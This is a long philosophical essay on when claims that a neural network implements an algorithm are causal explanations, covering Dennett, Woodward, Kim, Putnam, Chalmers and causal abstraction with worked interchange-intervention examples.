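Dennett proposed a middle position in his essay "Real Patterns" (1991). His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. One arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves only change state and don't move, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict much of the grid without working out every cell. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete listing, even if that description makes some mistakes.

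By this standard an algorithm can be more than a figure of speech, but whether it describes causes depends on which data contain the pattern. The fifteen letter-sound rules are shorter than a full list of the 125 pronunciations, so they are a real pattern in the outputs of every reading machine, including the one with 125 separate entries. Kepler's laws are likewise a real pattern in the motions of the planets. To distinguish a machine that embodies the rules from one that merely conforms to them, the data must also include the internal states and what happens when someone changes them, because a pattern in those data is a pattern in the causes.

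Dennett also allowed that two people could reasonably prefer different patterns in the same data, for example a simple one with many exceptions and a complicated one with few. He saw no further fact that would make one pattern the right one. This is harder to accept if the patterns predict different results for an experiment that nobody has done yet.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, gives a related account of what scientists gain from computational language. Someone who found a strange computer on a beach would probably describe its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates. This description projects the structure of a logical model onto the machine, which makes it easier to think of candidate models and to see which part of the machine each part of a model must match. Richmond's historical example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient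 Greek geared device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers can describe its pin and slot in terms of the moon's uneven motion without having to decide whether they represent the moon in a philosopher's sense.

Searle can be right that the 1s and 0s come from an observer, but whether the description is accurate still depends on the machine. If the gears did not interact as the astronomical model implies, calling them a model of the moon would not make the description accurate. An algorithmic explanation may borrow its terms from mathematics, but the dependencies it describes are between states of the machine.

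### Ensuring that some cause is present

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit went further in 1990, with what they called program explanation. Suppose that boiling water cracks a closed flask. One particular molecule may have struck the glass and broken the first bond, but "the water was boiling" is also a good explanation, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. On Jackson and Pettit's account, the molecule breaks the glass, and the temperature ensures that such a molecule is present, much as running a program ensures that the circuits will do something suitable. They therefore count the temperature as causally relevant.

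The account also applies to a network whose intermediate values are spread over many units. Suppose a network adds three numbers and represents the sum of the first two as a pattern across fifty units. The inputs 1 and 3 produce a slightly different pattern from the inputs 2 and 2, but if the third number is 5, both patterns lead to an output of 9. From the fact that the partial sum is 4, we can infer that the network was in one of a set of states that would all have led to 9, but not which one.

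This is very close to what Searle conceded when he said that a pattern shows that some cause or other is at work. He thought such information doesn't explain how a physical system works, but Jackson and Pettit thought it explains something the details leave out, since we can't learn from a report on a single molecule that the flask would have cracked anyway if that molecule had missed.

Program explanation may not cover every claim about algorithms. Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that the account works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. On the usual way of drawing this distinction, a higher-level property, such as temperature, belongs to a whole because of what its parts are like. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that meets a condition. A sleeping pill, for example, has the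 higher-order property of containing some chemical or other that causes sleep. Implementing A seems to be a higher-order property too, since it means having some states or other that play the roles of A's steps. If so, Bliss and Fernandez's objection applies to it, and an explanation that cites specific states located in the network would be safer than just saying that the network implements A.

### The cause that fits the effect

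James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets out interventionism, which has a simpler test for causes. Roughly, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. The cause doesn't have to push anything. On this view, an explanation is informative because it shows what would have happened if things had been different.

Suppose a hidden unit controls whether a network's output is on or off. On one input, the unit's activation is 0.73 and the output is on. A researcher sets the unit to several other values and changes nothing else.

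| Researcher sets the unit to | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | off |
| 0.49 | off |
| 0.51 | on |
| 0.73 | on |
| 0.95 | on |

The unit's value is a cause of the output by Woodward's test, since some changes to it switch the output off. But "the output is on because the unit is at 0.73" is misleading, as it suggests that 0.74 might have made a difference. "Because the unit is active at all" is too broad, since the unit is also active at 0.20, where the output is off. "Because the unit is above 0.5" identifies exactly which values turn the output on.

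Stephen Yablo called this fit between cause and effect proportionality. A proportional cause includes everything the effect required and nothing more. In his 1992 example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to cause the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the triangle's being red is the better candidate for the cause.

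The values in an algorithm can be proportional causes in the same way. Suppose a unit holds the partial sum, and later layers treat anything between 3.5 and 4.5 as a 4. Moving the unit from 4.0 to 4.3 then doesn't change the total, while moving it to 9 changes the total from 9 to 14. "The partial sum is 4" therefore fits the effect better than "the unit is at 4.0". If the move to 4.3 did change the total, the algorithm would be too coarse a description, and its intermediate values would not be proportional causes. Experiments can therefore help determine which level of description to use.

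Geiger and colleagues apply interventionism to computational explanation in general. They think computational explanations are distinctive because they use a computational model to identify the relevant causal structure. They require the model itself to have variables that one can intervene on, which rules out a bare mathematical function because it has no intermediate steps to change. Saying that a network computes a sum therefore doesn't identify an internal cause, but saying that it computes the sum by first adding two particular numbers may.

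Woodward's standard is hard to use in favour of the algorithm, though. If the best explanation is the one that lets us answer the most questions about what would have happened, more detail always seems better. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that high-level explanations do badly by this measure because they represent fewer of the features on which an outcome depends. Someone who knows both the threshold and the exact value of 0.73 can answer every question that someone who knows only the threshold can, and can also say that the unit would have to fall by 0.23 before the output switches off.

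Proportionality doesn't fully solve this, since one can choose variables to suit the answer. Suppose someone describes the unit with a variable that has only two values, 0.73 and 0.20. Every change in this variable changes the output, so 0.73 seems to fit the effect perfectly. To exclude this variable on the grounds that the unit can take other values, the interventionist needs a rule about which variables to allow. One can also say that a good explanation leaves out differences that don't affect the result, which is sensible in a network with billions of weights, but that is a standard of economy and is different from counting answers. The difficulty concerns which explanation is best and doesn't prevent the high-level property from being a cause, since both the exact value and the position above the threshold pass Woodward's basic test.

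### Does the lower level leave anything to do?

Jaegwon Kim argued that higher-level properties don't cause anything. His argument was about mental properties, but we can restate it for the unit at 0.73. That value, together with the rest of the network, is sufficient for the output. Being above 0.5 is a different property, because a unit at 0.95 has it too. If both properties caused the output, it would have two sufficient causes, like the death of someone hit by two fatal bullets at the same moment. It isn't plausible that every output of every network has two causes in this way, so only the exact value is a cause.

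Kim had a similar complaint about program explanation. If the temperature only ensures that some molecule will break the glass, he argued, it carries information about a cause without being one. Jackson and Pettit could largely accept this description, since they never said that the temperature itself breaks the glass. They disagree with Kim about whether ensuring that there is a cause is enough for causal relevance.

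Anyone who uses Kim's argument against algorithms has to explain why it doesn't also apply to activations. An activation of 0.73 is an abstract description of what happens on a chip. Different chips can store the number in different patterns of voltage, just as different activations can put a unit above the threshold. If the activation excludes being above the threshold as a cause, the voltages would seem to exclude the activation too. The argument would then give no reason to regard the weights and activations, rather than the algorithm, as the real causes.

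Interventionists reply that the comparison with two bullets is wrong. Someone could stop either bullet without stopping the other, but nobody can move a unit out of the range above 0.5 while keeping it at 0.73. A researcher therefore can't hold the exact value fixed and test whether being above the threshold has an extra effect. Since that test is impossible, the lack of a result is no evidence that the threshold does nothing. The researcher can, however, move the unit across the threshold, and the output changes when they do.

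Michael Baumgartner pointed out in 2009 that Woodward's original definition of an intervention seemed to require the impossible experiment, because the experimenter had to leave other causes of the effect undisturbed, and the exact value is one of those. Woodward later revised the definition to make an exception for properties that cannot vary independently. A follower of Kim could object that this exception assumes the point in dispute. Much of the disagreement is over the word "cause", which Kim uses for what produces an effect and Woodward for what makes a difference to it. They can still agree on what the output will be when someone edits the unit, which is usually what an engineer wants to know.

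### Explanations that may not be causal

Geiger and colleagues name Gualtiero Piccinini (2015) and Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi (2016) among the philosophers who deny that computational explanations are causal, though their reasons are quite different.

Piccinini objects that the counterfactual account doesn't distinguish computational explanation from ordinary causal explanation. If any reliable causal process counts as a computation, then calling something a computation adds nothing. He thinks a computing system must be a mechanism with the function of computing, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. A calculator that outputs 8 for 3 + 4 has therefore malfunctioned, but no orbit would count as a malfunction in a planet, because planets have no function. A computing system must also manipulate its states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what they are made of.

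This is a good reason to think that causal organisation isn't sufficient for computation. It doesn't follow that a computational explanation omits causes, since the mechanism still works by causes. The complaint doesn't trouble Campbell and Yang, who are happy for computational explanation to be a kind of causal explanation. They also doubt that anyone has a satisfactory theory on which functions are objective. If engineers trained a network to add, it is fairly natural to say that adding is its function. It's less clear whether one of its units has the function of holding a partial sum when nobody intended it to.

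Rusanen and Lappi hold that computational explanations track formal dependencies, which are mathematical, not causal. Suppose someone asks why a network that adds numbers in pairs needs three rounds to add eight of them. Each round can at best halve the number remaining, from eight to four, then two, then one. No intervention on the network could change this limit, which also applies to gears, brains and people with pencils. Rusanen and Lappi consider such an explanation complete in its own terms. In 2011, Piccinini and Carl Craver had treated explanations of this kind as sketches of a mechanism whose details were still missing.

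The mathematics seems to explain something that no list of causes would, but it explains only what must be true of any system that adds in pairs. Training could have produced a network that doesn't add in pairs, so an explanation of this network's behaviour will often also need the fact that it does. Changing an activation can't test the mathematics, and a proof can establish that the network adds in pairs only if it draws on the weights.

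### What triggers an output and what set it up

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) distinguishes triggering causes, which make something happen now, from structuring causes, which explain why the trigger has the effect it has. In one of his later examples, a terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and days later the general turns the key. Turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. Wiring the bomb is the structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key sets off a bomb instead of starting the engine.

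When a network given 3 and 4 outputs 7, the input is the trigger, and the activations carry its effect to the output. Training is the structuring cause. It adjusted the weights whenever the outputs differed from the correct sums, so addition helps explain why the network is as it is. The same is true of a network that has memorised all the answers, since it was also corrected against the correct sums. "It outputs 7 because of the rule of addition" can therefore be true of a network's history even if nothing inside the network performs addition.

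A network's training history can also explain why it has one procedure and not another. In Li and colleagues' experiments on reshuffled objects, for example, the order of the training examples could be a structuring cause of the procedure a model learned, but it would not be a step in that procedure.

Dretske wanted to show how the meaning of an internal state can matter to what a system does. He thought learning may connect a state to an action because of what the state indicates. Suppose that training strengthens the connections from a unit because the unit tracks the partial sum and this reduces errors. Then the fact that the unit indicates the partial sum helps explain why it came to control the output. We can't establish this by observing the network only after training. If an engineer typed the same weights into another machine, both networks would respond identically to every intervention,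 but their structuring causes would differ. Woodward would count the intermediate states as causes of the output in both networks.

### Criteria for explanations in interpretability

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose four criteria that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger product with its prompts and tools. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" gives a sequence of causes for a falling pen, but fails this criterion because there is no aether. The explanation must be causal-mechanistic, tracing the process step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Finally, it must be falsifiable.

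The causal-mechanistic criterion is the most important one for explanations that cite a rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations that cite a general law. For example, a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated, or because its atoms vibrated more vigorously and so moved further apart on average. Only the second explanation describes a mechanism. "The network outputs 7 because it obeys the rules of addition" is like the first. A mechanistic explanation would have to trace how the inputs 3 and 4 led to the output through particular states of the network.

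They also require an explanation to be faithful to more than the outputs. The intermediate values it predicts at each layer should closely match the network's activations on the inputs in question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the explanation's causal structure must match the network's at each stage, which would exclude a unit whose value matches but has no effect on later layers.

Requiring a chain without gaps favours more detail, while requiring proportionality favours less. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right precision depends on what someone wants to do. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, but a guarantee about its safety may need a much more detailed one. Two engineers can choose different levels of detail and both be right about what would happen if they changed a state at their level, so the causes themselves needn't be a matter of choice.

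### When citing the algorithm gives a cause

Suppose a network adds three single-digit numbers, and let A be the procedure of adding the first two and then the third. The views differ on when "it output 9 because it implements A" is a causal explanation. Under all of them, it is not one if the network only memorised the answer to each of the thousand possible inputs.

| View | "Because it implements A" is causal if |
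|---|---|
| Figurative view | someone carries out A consciously, or a programmer built A in and the explanation refers to that programmer's intentions |
| Real patterns | A gives a short and fairly accurate description of the internal states, including what happens when someone changes them (a short description of the outputs alone is not enough) |
| Program explanation | implementing A ensures that the network contains some activations sufficient for the output, whichever they are |
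| Interventionism with proportionality | changing the partial sum changes the output as A predicts, and finer differences between activations make no difference |
| Exclusion argument | implementing A is nothing more than having these particular weights and activations |
| Computation as a function of a mechanism | the network's parts produce the output by A's steps, and the network has the function of computing |
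| Formal dependence | someone adds a causal claim about this network, since the mathematics of A explains without citing causes |
| Triggering and structuring causes | the partial sum lies on the path from input to output (for the trigger), or the usefulness of tracking it explains why training produced these connections (for the structure) |
| Criteria for mechanistic interpretability | the explanation names real states of the network, follows them from input to output without gaps, and could fail a test |

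## Why a mapping alone is too cheap

"Because it implements A" can explain something only if some systems implement A and others don't. Kersten (2026), in the book review *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, observes that the common view that a laptop computes and a bucket of water doesn't is harder to justify than one might expect. The simplest test is to label a system's states with the algorithm's states and check only that whenever the system is in a state with one label, it goes on to a state with the label that comes next in the computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the simple mapping account and attributes the idea to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s.

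A physical system has far more states than a computation does, so some of its states have to be grouped together. An engineer, for example, treats every voltage above 5 as a 1. But the simple mapping account doesn't limit which states can be grouped. The encyclopedia gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. A NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, goes through the same sequence when its output feeds back into its input, so the rock is computing according to the simple mapping account.

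### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam generalised the problem in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the state that follows each one. Suppose the table has two entries, A → B and B → A, so the machine runs A, B, A, B.

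Putnam argued that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from its surroundings keeps affecting it. Let s1 be the range of states that the rock passes through in one minute, and let s2, s3 and s4 be the ranges for the next three minutes. If A means "s1 or s3" and B means "s2 or s4", the rock is in A, B, A and B in turn, which matches the table.

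The same method works for other automata. If a machine goes through the states A, B, C, C, we can define C as the rock being in "s3 or s4". The rock contributes only a series of distinct states, and the automaton's structure comes from whoever writes the labels.

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock can't receive a question or give an answer. He argued that a system implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. This weaker claim would be a bigger problem for explanations of networks, and a similar theorem holds for neural networks if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. A network that adds three numbers would implement every procedure that gives the same sums, including adding the first two numbers first and adding the last two first, so naming an algorithm would add no information beyond naming the function.

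Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He doesn't say how to find the pattern. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. He concedes that a stricter definition of computation, based partly on causal relations among program states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks his main objection would remain, because someone would still have to assign computational roles to physical states.

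### States that never occurred

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, looks for that stricter definition. He allows odd groupings such as "s1 or s3", because he doubts that there is an objective difference between natural and unnatural states. He objects that Putnam's labels only record what happened on one occasion. A system implements A → B only if it would go from any state labelled A, however it got there, to a state labelled B.

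The rock fails this test in two ways. First, it got from s1 to s2 partly because of its surroundings, and a passing cloud could have sent it into a state with no label. Second, the table may have entries that the run didn't use. Suppose it also contains C → D and D → C. A machine that starts in A never reaches C, but a system that implements the whole table would go to D if it were in C. Nothing in Putnam's rock corresponds to C. Chalmers concludes that the construction matches the states the automaton passes through on one run, called a trace, but not the automaton's structure.

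Jack Copeland made a related objection in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required the labels to be fixed first, so that the computation could then generate descriptions of the system's later states. Putnam chooses the computation first and then divides the rock's history to fit it. Putnam's mapping can't predict anything about the rock, because he needs to know what the rock did before he can assign the labels.

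### A clock, a dial and a list of inputs

Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position it starts in. Radioactive decay might do for the clock, and a mark on the surface for the dial. We can label each combination of clock state and dial position like this:

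| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | C |
| 4 | B | D |

With the dial at 1, the rock runs A, B, A, B, but if the dial had been at 2, it would have run C, D, C, D. The clock keeps going under any outside conditions. As long as it never runs out of new states, every entry in the automaton's table therefore holds for every labelled state, including those that never occurred. So a rock with a clock and a dial meets the stricter condition for every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind, since each of their states has only one possible successor.

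An automaton with inputs can branch, but we can still map it onto a system that keeps a list of all its inputs, because every sequence of inputs leaves that system in a different state. We label each list with the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. Chalmers imagines a device that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and an automaton that tests whether each number is prime but also always outputs 0. If the device has a dial and a list of its inputs, it implements the prime tester, even though it does no testing and the list has no effect on its output. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive. He considers requiring the states to be causally relevant to the output, but isn't sure that this would work.

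### States with parts

His solution is to divide each state into parts. A state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of values, one for each part, and the table gives each part's next value for the current values and any input. To implement the automaton, a system must have a separate region for each part, and every combination of values in those regions must lead to the next values the table specifies.

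An automaton might have two parts, X and Y, each of which holds 0 or 1. At each step, X takes on Y's value and Y stays the same, so if X starts at 0 and Y at 1, both are 1 after one step. To find this automaton in a rock, we could use the rock's left half for X and its right half for Y. We label the left half's first state 0 and its second state 1, and we label both states of the right half 1.

These labels match the run, but the table also implies that X would have stayed at 0 if Y had been 0. In fact, the left half would have gone into its second state, which we labelled 1, whatever the right half was doing, so the mapping fails. Adding a dial to the right half doesn't help, because the left half doesn't respond to it.

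To get around this, each region would have to respond to everything in all the others. Chalmers describes a system in which each region copies the full contents of every region, along with the input, at every step. One can then tell from each state exactly which combination produced it, and label the state accordingly. With three regions, the system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers thinks no physically possible system could do this for long, but he accepts that his definition should exclude it anyway. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each entry in the table, but leaves the details open.

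The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. Chalmers points out that in a computer with virtual memory, the value of a variable can move between physical locations, so no fixed region holds it. Distributed networks raise a similar difficulty. But the parts must still be independent in some sense. If any group of total states could count as "X is 1", that label could again mean something like "s1 or s3", and dividing the states into parts would achieve nothing. Chalmers doesn't settle how far the requirement can be relaxed.

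### One step or many

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, objects that combinatorial-state automata can perform any computation in a single step, because the transition table can make a part's next value depend in any way on all the current values. For example, an automaton that adds three numbers could have a part for each number and one for the total, with a table entry that sets the total to 9 when the numbers are 1, 3 and 5. It would never form a partial sum. Brown concludes that these automata don't represent algorithms clearly and aren't a model of computation in the usual sense.

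That is a good reason not to equate such automata with algorithms, but it is a weaker objection to a claim about a particular algorithm. Chalmers proposes to translate existing programs and machines into his automata, and he allows each part to depend on only a few others. Someone who thinks that a network adds the first two numbers first can specify an automaton with a part that holds their sum. A network with no such part would not implement that automaton. The definition of implementation doesn't specify how much can happen in one step, so the hypothesis about the network has to specify it.

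Brown adds that without further restrictions these automata can even "compute" functions that no algorithm can compute. This hardly affects trained networks. Chalmers mostly discusses automata with finitely many parts. Their tables are also finite, so a computer can always look up the answer.

Brown raises a more troublesome objection when he suggests that finite automata of this kind have trivial implementations if they take no inputs. Chalmers can't simply exclude such automata, because he wanted to use them to describe the mind of someone cut off from all sensation. The fact that networks take inputs is a weak defence, since one can also treat the input as the network's starting state, after which it runs without further input. Brown (2004), in *Implementation and indeterminacy*, had already complained that the automata are too loosely related to the systems that implement them. Requiring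 a uniform mechanism might help, but the requirement would need to be more precise than the one Chalmers suggests.

### Two computations in one circuit

The philosopher Oron Shagrir accepts that Chalmers has answered the rock objection, but argued in 2012 that one system can still implement several complex automata at once. He describes a circuit with two inputs and one output. The output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If only voltages above 5 count as 1, the circuit is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If all voltages above 2.5 count as 1, the same circuit is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

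| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 1 means above 5 | If 1 means above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | below 2.5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 1 and 7 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 and 7 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 7 | above 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Unlike Putnam's mapping, both of these group neighbouring voltages and hold for every input, not just for one run. Shagrir also describes a circuit that is an AND gate at both cut-offs. Alternating the two circuits in a chain of four gives AND, AND, AND, AND at the higher cut-off and AND, OR, AND, OR at the lower one. Engineers could build much larger systems in the same way.

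Shagrir argues against the idea that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, since a single machine could then have two minds. Chalmers had already accepted this possibility. Having two descriptions of one circuit is less of a problem for explaining behaviour. Both descriptions follow from how the circuit responds to three ranges of voltage, and both imply the same effects if someone changes a voltage. No experiment on the circuit alone could therefore show that one is right and the other wrong.

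One could instead look at what the circuit is connected to. If its output drives a motor that starts only above 5 volts, AND seems the better description. Shagrir replies that another motor might turn slowly between 2.5 and 5 volts, and someone would then have to decide whether turning slowly counts as moving. The users of a trained network usually decide what its outputs mean, but not what its intermediate states mean. So evidence that a network implements one algorithm doesn't automatically count against it implementing another.

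### Transitions that a run never uses

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, questions whether states that never occurred should matter. He borrows a machine from Alan Turing, in which a wheel clicks through three positions unless a brake stops it. The brake is an input, so the machine can branch. But if we know the brake will stay off for six steps, we also know the wheel will run 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's milometer can match this run if we map its first and fourth readings to position 1, its second and fifth to position 2, and its third and sixth to position 3.

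Bishop claims only to match a single run of a program, but argues that this is enough for an argument about conscious experience. In his thought experiment, a robot sees a red square and has an experience of red because of the program it is running. An engineer then deletes every branch of the program that the robot doesn't take. This leaves a fixed sequence of states, which any open physical system could match by Putnam's method. Bishop thinks it implausible that deleting instructions that never run could change the robot's experience. He concludes that if running the program gives the robot experiences, every open system has them too, and he takes this to refute the view that experience depends on functional organisation.

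Chalmers objected that the final robot is like a clockwork toy, because it no longer responds to what is in front of it. Bishop replied that a fault that left a red square permanently in the original robot's image memory would make it equally unresponsive without changing its experience. But if someone wrote a blue square into the original robot's memory, its program would process the new image and it could report blue, whereas the final robot would still report red.

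It is hard to say whether that difference matters to experience, and Chalmers acknowledges that a similar 1989 argument by Tim Maudlin needs separate treatment. But the difference clearly matters to which algorithm a robot implements. The original program includes instructions for blue squares and the stripped one doesn't, so an engineer predicting what the robot will do next needs to know which program it has.

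### What a claim of implementation has to specify

Mappings are easy to find when physical states can be grouped freely, so several philosophers would limit the grouping. Peter Godfrey-Smith would require physical states with the same label to resemble each other. According to Shagrir, Matthias Scheutz would start from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, that already sorts states into types. Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 book, which Kersten reviews, requires a physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as its label. The warming rock fails this test because someone who knows that it is at T+2 knows that it has reached the second 0 in the sequence, which they couldn't learn from the label 0 alone.

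That condition might be too demanding for a network whose pattern for a partial sum of 4 varies slightly with the numbers added. The exact pattern then contains more information about the computation than "the partial sum is 4" does, even if later layers ignore the difference. On a strict reading, the network would fail the test even though it adds the numbers as the hypothesis describes.

Someone who claims that a network adds the first two numbers and then the third must at least say which part holds the partial sum, which part holds the third number, and which activations count as which values. The network's states must then affect one another as the algorithm requires, including in combinations that no ordinary input produces. Copying a partial sum of 9 into the run on 1, 3 and 5 tests one such combination, which no list of ordinary runs could include because 1 and 3 don't add up to 9.

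## Causal abstraction as a definition of implementation

The theory of causal abstraction expresses these requirements as a single equation. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models of the same process, one detailed and one simple, and requires matching interventions on them to have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers have used the theory to relate detailed and simplified models of the weather and the brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose the theory as an account of what it takes to implement a computation.

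### Variables and mechanisms

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both, and no otherwise. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers argued that neural networks could not generalise correctly on such tasks.

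A circuit with three gates solves the task for objects that are either 0 or 1. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. B1 compares the inputs A1 and A2, B2 compares A3 and A4, and C compares B1 with B2. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0, which means "different relations".

If someone intervenes on the circuit by holding B2 at 1, the inputs A3 and A4 no longer affect the answer, and C changes from 0 to 1. The circuit's causal model consists of the seven variables, their mechanisms and the effects of such interventions. The separate parts of Chalmers's automata and the cells on a Turing machine's tape are also variables in this sense.

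### Two routes to the same state

The central condition of causal abstraction is:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | the detailed, low-level model (here, the network) |
| H | the simpler, high-level model (here, the algorithm) |
| i | an intervention on the network |
| L_i | the network with that intervention in place |
| Run | the values of all of a model's variables once it has finished computing |
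| τ (tau) | the alignment map, which translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm |
| ω (omega) | the map that translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm |
| H_ω(i) | the algorithm with the translated intervention in place |

On the left side of the equation, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run the algorithm. Both sides must give the same state for every intervention that ω translates. Putnam's labels for the rock match only what happened on one run, so they satisfy the equation only for the intervention that changes nothing.

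The two maps can leave out many of the network's activations and many interventions on them, but they must cover every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it. This requirement rules out mappings that ignore the parts of an algorithm that a particular run doesn't use.

### The circuit in thirteen units

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand that satisfies the condition for the three-gate circuit. It has four input units, two hidden layers of four units each and one output unit. Every unit after the inputs turns a negative sum into 0.

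The first hidden layer contains the subtracting units described earlier, once for each pair. The two units for a pair add up to the size of the gap between its inputs. We can call this gap p for the first pair and q for the second. The second hidden layer holds p − q and q − p, with negative results replaced by 0, as well as p and q themselves. The weights into the output unit are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives:

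output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

An output of 0 means "same relation", and a positive output means "different relations". With inputs of 0 and 1, there are only four cases to check.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum at the output unit | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same relation |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different relations |
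| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different relations |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same relation |

The minus signs in the last set of weights are necessary. With +0.99 in both places, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, so the network would wrongly classify the input as "different relations". The larger network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe for the same task also subtracts the two gaps, each multiplied by slightly less than 1. If the multiplier were exactly 1, the two middle rows would give 0 and the network would classify every input as "same relation".

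The network would make mistakes on some other numbers. If both pairs differ but one gap is more than 199 times the other, the output is positive. This doesn't count against the match with the circuit, because the circuit's inputs can only be 0 or 1, so larger numbers have no translation into circuit inputs.

### Constructive abstraction

To apply the equation, we have to match units to variables. The four input units correspond to A1 to A4, and the output unit corresponds to C. The first two units of the first hidden layer together correspond to B1, which is 1 if their values are equal and 0 otherwise. The other two units of that layer correspond to B2 in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. These choices determine τ and ω.

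A constructive abstraction is a simpler model that satisfies the equation under maps of this kind, which match its variables to non-overlapping groups of low-level variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that such an alignment always amounts to dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Dropping the second hidden layer reduces our network from thirteen variables to nine, and merging two pairs of units leaves seven, as many as the circuit has. Merging values then turns the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the first two hidden units into the single value "differ".

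Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect merging values with Yablo's pigeon example. Later layers respond the same way to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so "the first pair differs" is a more proportional cause of the answer than "the units hold 1 and 0".

The maps should also leave out states that the network never reaches. No input sets the first two hidden units to (1, 1), but a researcher could force them into that state. The rule for B1 would treat these equal values as a match, but the later layers would respond as if there were a gap of 2. If the second pair matched, the output would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network would answer "different relations" where the circuit answers "same relation". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid such counterexamples by defining the maps for hidden units only on values that some input produces. This seems reasonable for explaining what the network does with its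 inputs, but even if the network matches the circuit under these maps, we learn nothing about activations outside that range.

### Swapping one relation

Interchange interventions stay within this range because they take each inserted value from a run on another input. The input the network is processing is called the base, and the input that supplies the inserted value is called the source.

Suppose the base is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0. The first hidden layer holds 0, 0, 0, 1 on the base and 1, 0, 0, 0 on the source. The network classifies both as "different relations", because each has one matching pair. We then copy the first two hidden units from the source run into the base run, so that the layer holds 1, 0, 0, 1. The second hidden layer becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. The sum at the output unit is −1.98, so the output is 0, which means "same relation".

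In the circuit, the same swap sets B1 to 0, its value on the source, and leaves B2 at 0, its value on the base. Gate C then outputs 1, meaning "same relation", so the two models agree. As in the example of adding three numbers, their answer is wrong for both inputs.

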